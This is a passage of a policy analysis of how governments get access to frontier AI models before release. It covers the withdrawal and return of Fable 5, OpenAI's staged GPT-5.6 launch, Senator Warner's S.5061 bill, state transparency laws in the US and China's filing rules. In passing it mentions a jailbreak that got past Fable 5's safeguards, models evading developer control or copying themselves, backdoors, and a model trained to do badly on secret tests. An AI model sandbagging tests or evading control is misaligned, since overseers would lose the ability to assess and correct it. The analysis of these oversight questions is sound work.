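On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more coding requests that were harmless. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

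In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also offered staff to work with government testers, computing power for the testers' research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. These commitments are voluntary, although Anthropic announced them on the day the export controls ended.

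The government tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Its testers either missed the technique that Amazon found within three days of release, or found something similar and did not think it dangerous. Either way, Anthropic still had to withdraw the model despite giving the government early access.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners, this time before the model's launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

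OpenAI had already shown officials GPT-5.6's capabilities and its launch plans. On 26 June it opened the model to around 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Officials approved customers case by case and hoped the delay would help intelligence agencies spot threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

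The company's own tests gave some reason for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, found bugs in Firefox and in Chromium, the software underlying Google Chrome. It also found some of the building blocks of an attack, but under the test conditions it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) concluded that the model was below the company's threshold for critical cyber risk, but acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use it.

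OpenAI presented its cooperation as a short-term step toward a wider launch. It objected to making the process permanent because limited access "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was blunter on social media, where he opened the announcement with "Bad news". Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the White House cleared the wider launch after technical testing and discussions with OpenAI's executives. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

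### Is the scheme voluntary?

OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen the government remove a competitor's best models in a single evening without publishing its reasons. Most customers had to wait for officials to agree before they could use GPT-5.6, as they would have under a licensing system.

The Center for American Progress argues that a scheme isn't really voluntary if the government punishes companies that don't comply with its requests. Anthropic's case is weak evidence for that claim. The company had given the government access before launch, and it said it had worked closely with officials for ten weeks as they developed the approach behind the order. If the withdrawal was a punishment, it was probably not for refusing to take part. The Center points to a separate legal fight between Anthropic and the Defense Department, so retaliation is possible, but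 the dispute does not show that it was the motive. The Center also concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues more convincingly that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were available, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. Whatever the officials intended, the episode showed that they could block a model for everyone. Any developer that now receives a request from the White House has to consider what might happen if it refuses.

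The order is therefore voluntary, but complying with it is not really voluntary for a leading developer with a launch date. The system also differs from ordinary licensing. A company applying for approval of a new drug knows what evidence to file, roughly when it will hear back and how to appeal. OpenAI had no published criteria to meet, and the government had no deadline to answer. A formal licence would have restricted OpenAI more on paper, but it would also have given the company more protection.

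Two commentators at the legal site Just Security criticised the order before the withdrawal. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order created the framework for a workable system but should have made participation compulsory. A statute could answer both complaints, provided it set out what the government may do with its access.

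### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Warner's S.5061 would require a developer to give the NSA a covered model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. The developer would have to hand over everything the agency needs to run the model on its own, including the weights, configuration files and software libraries. Before the model entered commerce, the developer would also have to register it in a public registry kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

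The NSA would then share guidance with the developer, which could ignore it. As King & Spalding explain, the bill requires no approval and does not compel a company to fix what the testers find. A company could release its model even if the NSA had not finished testing it. The bill also does not specify how companies would take part in a classified review, which could be a problem for those whose engineers lack security clearances.

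The table shows when access would start for the example release. The second column applies if partners and the public get the model at the same time. The third applies if the 20 preview customers are trusted partners under the order and supplying them counts as commerce under the bill. The last row shows the effect of a longer period.

| Access period | Everyone gets the model on 1 August | Preview customers get it on 15 July |
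|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, if the company offers the full 30 days | 2 July | 15 June |
| S.5061, 21 days | 11 July | 24 June |
| A 45-day period, for comparison | 17 June | 31 May |

Twenty-one days is short for a thorough evaluation. It contains 15 working days, fewer than the 20 working days that the EU's Code of Practice sets out as appropriate for most outside evaluations. A 30-day period would contain about 20. The NSA would also need time to set the model up on its own machines, so it might have less than three weeks for testing.

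A developer that withheld access could face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the NSA's guidance. The attorney general would first have to send a notice and allow seven days to comply. If the example company launched on 1 August without giving the NSA access, received a notice on 3 August and still refused, the minimum fine from 11 August to the end of the year would total $14.3 million. That is 1.6% of its 2026 revenue of $900 million, and far less than the $324 million it spent on computing for the training run.

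The seven-day grace period could weaken the duty further. The company might hand over the model on 10 August and argue that it had complied in time, even though the public would already have had it for nine days. Congress could prevent this by limiting the grace period to companies that gave access late but before release.

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes the testing as part of a wider bill that would also create a voluntary incident reporting system modelled on the one in aviation. A developer would therefore have to give its model to the NSA before release, but would not have to report a later incident, such as the model breaking into a hospital's computer systems, unless another law required it.

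### Arguments over compulsory access

#### Security

The main argument for requiring companies to give the government access is that a voluntary scheme works only for those that join. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short. The developers least likely to volunteer are probably the reckless ones, whose models most need outside testing.

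Early access is particularly useful against cyberattacks because defenders can act on what they learn. If testers use the example model to find a flaw in hospital software on 5 July, the software's maker has almost four weeks to fix it before the public launch. People can't be patched against a pathogen the way software can, so if testers found that the model could guide a novice through making one, the remedy would be better safeguards or a delayed release. S.5061 would let the NSA recommend these measures but not require them.

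It is hard to judge how well government testing works because the results are secret. The Fable 5 episode is a reason to keep expectations modest. A few teams with a few weeks cannot try everything that millions of users will, so monitoring after release is needed as well as access before it.

#### Delay

A fixed testing period need not delay a launch. The example company has three months between the end of training and release, and it needs much of that time for its own tests. Government testers could work alongside its staff from 11 July without delaying the release. The burden would be heavier for a company that released a new version every month, if each version needed its own 21-day testing period.

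OpenAI complained instead that the government had asked it to keep most customers waiting for GPT-5.6 when the model was ready. Attackers look for flaws whether or not defenders have the latest model, so keeping it from defenders also creates a security risk. That argument supports giving many defenders early access and setting a deadline for the government's decision, but it is not a strong argument against testing.

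#### Secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. A company that knew them could train its model to do badly on them and avoid being covered, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA most. These reasons do not apply to the rules on which kinds of model are covered, who carries out the review and how a company can dispute the result, because publishing those rules would not help an attacker.

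Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect, because the public has no list of partners or written decisions to check. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while leaving out its Democratic counterpart. It also imagines the administration holding back one company's model while clearing that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center presents no evidence that either has happened.

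#### Large and small companies

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours established companies. Those invited to the White House can prepare for the review, while open-source developers, most of whom were left out of the preview, have to guess. A start-up about to train its first frontier model would not know what security officials expected or how much time to set aside for the review.

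The framework has mixed effects on competition. Companies with less advanced models are likely to fall outside it, so they can launch without waiting, and open models are exempt. Trusted partners may gain a larger advantage. For example, a cybersecurity company that gets a model two weeks before its competitors can find flaws and sell fixes that they cannot yet offer. Publishing a rule for choosing partners would reduce this problem, as would giving every qualified defender in an industry access at the same time.

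War on the Rocks argues that the government should apply whatever process it applied to Anthropic to OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Meta and any other developer whose models raise similar concerns. S.5061 would come closer to this than the present system does, because its duty would cover any model that met the definition, whether or not officials had invited the developer to a meeting.

#### Leaks

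Giving a government access creates another place from which someone could steal a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. The risk would be greatest under S.5061, since the NSA would receive the weights themselves. A single breach could expose several companies' unreleased models, perhaps without safeguards.

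Alternatively, officials could test a model while it stays on the developer's servers, but the developer could then record the questions, which would defeat the purpose of a classified benchmark. A sensible compromise would be to run most tests there and move the weights to a government facility only for the classified ones. The August framework's staff restrictions, secure storage and access logs are useful protections for the classified tests, although outsiders cannot check whether agencies comply.

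#### Foreign customers

Lawfare published a broader warning that sudden restrictions discourage foreign governments and businesses from depending on American AI. Its evidence is that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to around 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before the June withdrawal, and low prices probably explain a good part of it. OpenRouter users also switch models more easily than most businesses do.

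Still, a company in Singapore that lost Fable 5 overnight had good reason to look for a backup. A fixed testing period before release would not give customers the same reason, because they would not yet have built anything on the model. The warning is mainly an argument against surprise withdrawals, which S.5061 would not prevent. The Commerce Department would keep its export-control powers, so a company could give the NSA its full 21 days, launch on time and still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

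#### A power to block releases

Some critics of the June withdrawal accept that the government may need to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

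Combining compulsory access with a power to order short delays would be better than the present system or S.5061 alone. If testers found a grave danger in the example model on 20 July, officials could order a short delay and would have to give the company their reasons. The company could challenge the order before a judge cleared to see the evidence. Under S.5061, the NSA could only send guidance and hope the company followed it, or ask the Commerce Department to use export controls again.

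## Publishing a report at release: California, New York and Illinois

Government testers publish little of what they find, and the EU keeps most of a Model Report confidential. The public therefore learns about a new model's dangers mainly from the report that California, New York and Illinois require its developer to publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing one core template.

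New York's legislature first passed a different version of the RAISE Act, then repealed and replaced it in March 2026 through the State Senate's *S. 8828*, whose publication rules follow California's almost word for word. The amendment also gives developers more time to prepare by moving the start date to January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

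### What the report must contain

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before it deploys a new frontier model, or at the same moment. The same applies to a substantially modified version of an existing model. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists seven facts that every such report must include:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
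- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

None of these facts concerns how dangerous the model is. A start-up with no revenue could release a model as capable as the example company's and comply by publishing seven lines about it.

Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, must also summarize four things about catastrophic risk. The table shows what the example company might write.

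| What the summary must cover | A possible entry for the example release |
|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk made under the company's framework | In June 2027 we tested whether the model could help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks alone or evade our control |
| The results | The model passed our threshold for cyberattacks and stayed below the other two |
| The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved | An outside company tested hacking for 20 working days; only our own staff tested the rest |
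| Other steps taken under the framework | Senior staff reviewed the results and approved the release with a filter on hacking requests |

These entries would take up less than a page, and the statutes set no minimum length. A company can lawfully report that it used no outside evaluators. The report has to cover only the assessments that the company made under its own framework, so it need not mention a test for loss of control if the framework doesn't.

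A developer can include all of this in a longer document, such as a system card, so the law added little work for companies that already published one. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies SB 53 would cover "are basically already doing these things".

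The one requirement Illinois adds is that the four summaries be machine-readable, so that others can verify claims about the model more easily. The statute does not name a format, so one company could publish a spreadsheet and another a web page. Software could read both, but someone would still have to match their entries.

The New York office that administers the RAISE Act can make rules, and it may consider requiring developers to publish more or to send the office their frameworks. The publication rules in California and Illinois give no agency a similar power.

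### The framework behind the report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. Four directly concern a release: the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies, how it reviews both before deployment, and how it uses outside assessors. Four others concern the company's own conduct: its internal governance, security for unreleased weights, response to incidents and internal use of models. The last two are how the company takes account of national and international standards, and how it updates the framework.

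California and Illinois require a company to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A promise to consult outside experts where appropriate might be enough in California, but New York could reasonably expect the company to state which risks the experts assess and at what stage. A company that publishes one framework for all three states will have to meet New York's standard.

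No state sets the thresholds. The example company could decide that a model is dangerous when it can help a novice attack a small business, or only when it can shut down a national power grid. Either choice would be lawful if the company published its threshold and followed it.

The example company has to publish its framework well before it releases the model. It becomes a large frontier developer when it starts training on 1 February 2027, and neither California nor New York gives it a grace period, so a cautious company would publish by that date, six months before the launch. Outsiders would then have time to criticize the framework's thresholds, although they could not yet know whether the model would cross them.

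The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define the term.

The 30-day deadline lets a developer release a model before publishing a change to its threshold. Suppose the example company finds on 25 July that its model has crossed the cyber threshold, and raises the threshold the same day. It has until 24 August to publish the change, more than three weeks after customers get the model. But the transparency report is still due by 1 August, and it must summarize the results. If the company wrote that the model was below its threshold and let readers assume it meant the old one, the statement would be misleading, which the law forbids. The company would have to disclose the change early or word its summary very carefully. Requiring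 developers to publish any change to a threshold before they rely on it would close this gap.

### Redactions

The three laws let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe in the published version what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the full text for five years.

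If the example company's tests produced a working method for making a toxin, the company could, on public safety grounds, replace the method with a note. It could not remove the finding that the model had produced such a method merely because the finding might alarm customers. Protecting other companies' secrets is not a separate ground for removal, so an outside evaluator that wants to protect its test questions would need the developer to justify removing them on grounds of public safety or the developer's own cybersecurity.

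Trade secrecy is the hardest reason for a redaction to check, because a company can plausibly claim that almost any detail of its testing would help a competitor. Bloomberg Law reported in November 2025 that companies were unsure how to protect trade secrets while complying with SB 53. California and New York do not require a company to send the unredacted text to any office, so nobody outside the company routinely compares it with the published version. In Illinois, an auditor will be able to do so from 2028.

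A developer may seldom need to redact its report, because the law requires only summaries. If a detail such as a test result would reveal too much, the company can leave it out of the summary. It then has no redaction to explain, and readers can't see that anything was omitted.

### False and misleading statements

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. The rule appears to also cover interviews, advertisements and testimony to legislators, because it is not limited to the transparency report.

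A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose the example company reports that its model cannot plan a cyberattack, and it later emerges that a fault in the test software hid this ability. The company is protected if it had checked the software with ordinary care. If executives published the result after engineers had warned them that the test was broken, they would struggle to show that relying on it was reasonable, even if they sincerely believed it.

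A statement can also mislead by leaving something out. If three outside teams tested the model for biological risk and one found a serious problem, it would be misleading for the company to say that "independent experts found no serious risk," even though two of the teams found none. A company that said nothing about the teams' conclusions would be less likely to break this rule, although a large developer would still have to summarize its results.

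### Ownership filings in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois, but not California, also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement about who they are. In New York, developers file it with the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois, with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts for official inquiries, and its owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it and everyone who has done so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. Suppose a founder owned 40% of the example company, a cloud provider 20% and an investment fund 12%. The company would have to name all three while it was private, but none once its shares were publicly traded. US securities rules partly fill this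 gap, because they already require large shareholders of listed companies to identify themselves.

A company must renew the statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. It must file again sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information materially changes. Developers also pay a share of what each state spends to administer its law.

Both states require a large developer to have a current statement on file while it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to a condition for release, but it falls well short of an approval requirement. The statement contains nothing about the model's risks, and the statutes do not require officials to assess the model before accepting the statement.

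New York and Illinois must both publish lists of filers, which may be the most useful result of their laws. Outsiders have so far had to guess which companies the laws cover. Illinois General Assembly records and their New York counterparts will show which companies accept that they are covered, and readers will easily notice if a well-known developer is missing from both lists.

### When each duty begins

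Under the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly, the Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the framework and the audit have a later date, 1 January 2028. The transparency report has no date of its own, so it is due for any release from the start of 2027. Law firms' summaries can give different impressions of these dates. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes "many substantive compliance obligations" as beginning in 2028, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "certain obligations", including the audit.

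| Duty | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, published online | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with machine-readable summaries |
| Frontier AI framework, published online | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, "in detail" | 1 January 2028 |
| Ban on false or misleading statements | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
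| Ownership statement | None | 1 January 2027, to the office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027, to the state emergency management agency |
| Incident reports and internal-use summaries | 1 January 2026, to the Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2027, to the same New York office | 1 January 2027, to the same Illinois agency; incidents also to the attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | 1 January 2028, with a redacted report to the agency and the attorney general |

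National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) confirms the California start date, although some of that law's provisions begin later.

Illinois's requirements take effect on different dates. During 2027, a large developer must summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, but the state does not yet require it to have a framework. A company operating only in Illinois could therefore argue that it had nothing to summarize. That argument would not help the example company, because California and New York require it to have a framework.

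In Illinois, a developer can meet all of the Act's requirements, including its publication duties, by complying with a federal law that the state agency has designated as equivalent. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting. To qualify in Illinois, the federal law would have to require outside audits and incident reports at least as strict as the state's, and no current federal law does. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, complying with it could replace publishing the Illinois report, even without preemption.

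### Matching a system card to SB 53

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in stages, which makes its cards for the model a good test of how the list works. Only SB 53 was in force at the time. OpenAI published the first card when the limited preview began on 26 June 2026. The preview customers were using the model rather than evaluating it for OpenAI, so a report was probably due that day.

The main card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), came out with the general release on 9 July. It covers three versions of the model: Sol, Terra and Luna. Its opening paragraphs address six of the eleven items on SB 53's list.

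| SB 53 item | What the opening of the card contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | The card is on OpenAI's own site | Present |
| Release date | A publication date of 9 July 2026, the day of general release | Present |
| Intended uses | Sol is the flagship, Terra a capable cheaper option, and Luna the fastest and most cost-efficient | Thin: this describes a product range more than its uses |
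| Catastrophic risk assessments | Ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement | Present, with no separate rating for loss of control |
| Results of the assessments | All three versions rated High for the first two risks and below High for the third | Present |
| Other steps under the framework | Safeguards adapted to what each version can do | Present in outline |

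The other five items are the contact route, the languages, the kinds of output, the restrictions on use and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can put them anywhere in the card, not just in the opening, but must include them because SB 53 requires a report "containing" the information. A usage policy or help page elsewhere on the company's website may not be enough unless the card links to it.

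The ratings come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its method for grading dangerous abilities. "High" means little to a reader who has not looked up the definition there. The rating also does not show how likely the model is to contribute to harm on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The law requires only the results of the company's own assessments, so OpenAI does not have to explain the ratings or convert them into that likelihood.

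Loss of control is one of the catastrophic risks under SB 53, and it became the subject of a complaint after OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so.

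Whether that would break SB 53 depends on what OpenAI's framework required and what the company did. If OpenAI made the assessment under its framework but did not summarize it, the transparency report was incomplete. If the framework required an assessment that OpenAI never made, the company failed to follow its own framework. If the commitment was not part of the framework, or did not apply to this model, OpenAI may have broken a promise without breaking either duty. Outsiders can find a mismatch in the public documents, but they may need OpenAI's internal records to explain it.

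The list is also a low standard. *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, a commentary on the preview card, calls the card "a light read" and finds that OpenAI's cards lack much of what Anthropic's contain. A card can contain much less than a competitor's and still be lawful. Companies also publish much that is outside the law's scope. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, covers how the model handles requests to help with fraud and how it treats users under 18. Both topics matter to the public, but neither is a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

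#### Cards that change after release

On 6 August, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of Sol and published a new card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) labels the versions by month because the July models were still running in Codex, the company's coding agent, and in ChatGPT Work. Without the labels, readers could apply the August results to a July model. The new card does not prove that OpenAI considered the update a "substantial modification" under the law, because companies can publish more than they have to.

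OpenAI also edits cards after publishing them. According to the change log in its GPT-6 Astra card (OpenAI, 2026), the company added results from updated alignment tests on 22 September and a section on a new agent product a week later. A regulator judging whether a report was complete at release needs the version that was online that day, but the state laws do not require a change log or an archived copy. A developer without either could add a missing item later, and readers would have no easy way to tell.

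### What the example company must have online

If nobody but testers uses the model before the launch, the example company must have the following on its website by 1 August 2027:

- a transparency report, or a system card that contains one, with the seven facts and four summaries
- a machine-readable version of the summaries, for Illinois
- its current frontier AI framework, which should have been there since 1 February
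- a note explaining each redaction, wherever the explanation would not itself reveal the secret

If the 20 business customers get the model on 15 July, all of this is due that day. The company cannot publish a short version for the preview and add the risk summaries in August.

The company must also have filed its ownership statements. It has engineers in New York, so it needs a statement on file there when training starts on 1 February. If it does no development in Illinois, it can wait to file there until it first offers the model to customers in the state. It must keep the unredacted text of its report until at least the summer of 2032.

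If the company's November update counts as a substantial modification under its framework, the company will need to publish a second report that includes summaries of any new risk assessments made under the framework.

### Is the day of release too late?

On 1 August, the public would learn that the example model had passed the company's cyber threshold, and attackers could start using the model at the same moment. The date is a Sunday, so state officials might not read the report until the next day. A hospital or software company would have no time to strengthen its defences before the release.

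Some critics argue that more time would not help much, because the law does not require anyone to act on the report's findings. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions" and does not prohibit the deployment of dangerous models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no emergency mechanism and does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it has found in a deployed model.

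A large developer must follow its own framework, so if it commits in that framework to a safeguard above a certain threshold, it must apply the safeguard. But a developer that committed to little could publish an alarming result and release the model the same day without breaking the law.

Defenders of SB 53, including Singer and colleagues, reply that it was meant to produce evidence for later laws to build on. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the bill as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. On this view, a report published on the day of release is still useful because researchers, competitors and employees can compare it with the framework and the model's behavior.

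A company that knows a state can sue it over a false statement has a reason to have its lawyers and engineers check the report before publishing it. The duty can therefore affect a release even though it gives no one outside the company time to intervene. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

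The defence is persuasive for companies that make specific claims, but weaker for those that write vaguely, because "we found the risk acceptable" is much harder to prove false than a test score. Liability for false statements may even encourage vagueness, since a prosecutor could challenge any number in a report. New York counteracts this by requiring detail in the framework, but no state requires the same detail in the risk summaries.

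Publishing every report two weeks early would be a poor remedy. Outsiders could not test a model they did not have, companies often run tests until just before launch, and the wait would do little good for most releases. The case for early publication is much stronger when a model crosses one of the developer's own danger thresholds or when anyone will be able to download its weights. In those cases, a brief public warning that leaves out details useful to attackers would give defenders some time to prepare. The example company, whose model passed its cyber threshold in June, could have given that warning by mid-July.

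## Registration and safety filings in China and South Korea

The example company can lawfully launch on 1 August in Europe and the United States without waiting for an official to reply, but in China it would have to wait. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first test it against a government standard and complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. South Korea's system is closer to California's. Developers of models above a compute threshold submit safety results to a ministry, but they don't need its permission to release a model.

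### Which services China's rules cover

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The rules have no compute threshold, so they cover even a small model in a popular app. They do not cover research and development, however capable the model, or companies that use AI without offering it to the public.

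Article 17 requires a security assessment if a service can influence public opinion or mobilize people. The legal publisher Mondaq calls this assessment a pivotal step in bringing a product to market. A general chatbot almost certainly needs one, because its users can ask about politics and the news.

The example release is outside these rules because the company launches only in the United States and Europe. The company would have to file if it also opened the chatbot to users in Shanghai, but not if it sold access to a Chinese carmaker for the carmaker's own engineers. A Chinese start-up that built a public app on the model would need to file and might well fail. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier version of the test standard from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, required such companies to use a foundation model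 that had already completed a filing.

Foreign brands can complete the filing process. Apple completed a filing for the generative AI service on its tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), a Chinese business news report. This is weak evidence that a foreign model could complete the process, because Apple may be relying on a Chinese partner's model.

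### How a filing works

A company applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national administration completes the filing. Under the 2024 requirements, the company submits a safety assessment report, which it can write itself or commission from an outside agency. The report marks each provision of the standard as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable".

An app that simply calls a model with a completed filing needs only to register with the local office. Once it is live, it must show users which model it runs on and that model's filing or registration number.

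Although this process is legally a filing in China, in practice it works much like a licence, because a company must wait for the regulator to accept its application and issue a filing number.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a national filing and 955 apps had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The administration completed 133 of those filings in September and October. At the end of June, the totals were 988 filings and 598 registrations, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Registrations thus grew by 60% in four months and filings by 26%, which suggests that more companies are building on models that someone else has taken through the full filing process.

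The notice does not give the number of applications or refusals, or how long each filing took, so outsiders cannot use it to work out a typical wait. The example company would therefore find it difficult to plan its launch. The tests need a finished model, so the company could not apply before 1 May 2027. It could launch in China on 1 August, the same day as elsewhere, if the process took less than three months, but otherwise Chinese users would get the model later.

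### What the Chinese test measures

The current test is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image or promoting terrorism
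- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or invasion of privacy
- inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance

The company then writes its own banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. The table gives the minimum size of each bank and sample, and the pass marks.

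| What the company tests | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
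| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |

The bank of questions the model should answer must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. In a sample of 300, the model can refuse at most 15. A company therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse anything political, and the model must discuss these subjects without producing prohibited content.

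The data rules would be harder for a foreign developer to meet. A 10% sample of the example model's training data would contain 6 trillion tokens. The company would also need collection records for data it gathered itself, consent for personal information, and a reasonable mix of Chinese and foreign sources. It chose its data before training began on 1 February, so it could not easily correct a problem with the mix if it decided in June to enter the Chinese market.

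A company must also let users opt out of having what they type used for training, for example through a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. It must handle complaints and let parents limit children's use. The company must repeat its own safety assessment after an important update, such as the one the example company plans for November.

*Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, published by CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, concludes that the Chinese standards reflect leaders' concerns about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also expresses doubt about how closely companies will follow them in the rush to develop new models.

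### How far the review reaches dangerous capabilities

The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to help build a weapon, break into a network or escape its developer's control. The bank of questions that a model should refuse could include a request for bomb-making instructions, under terrorism. But unlike the tests behind an EU Model Report, the Chinese test would show only whether the model refused, so a model able to explain how to make a nerve agent could pass if it usually refused to do so.

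The pass marks also suit offensive content better than dangerous knowledge. A chatbot that answers one question in twenty offensively does fairly little harm with each answer. But if it reveals a step in making a pathogen one time in twenty, an attacker can keep asking until it does. If each attempt at a forbidden question had an independent 95% chance of refusal, someone who tried 14 times would have a 51% chance of getting at least one answer.

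The 2024 requirements covered frontier risks in a single sentence, with no question bank or pass mark. Companies were to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The main chapters of the 2025 standard leave out these instructions, although companies must check their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger.

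The regulator's 2026 notices don't suggest that it has begun to review dangerous capabilities either. In the latest notice, it singles out three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction. These services raise questions about content and user protection, but have little to do with the catastrophic risks that US law covers.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

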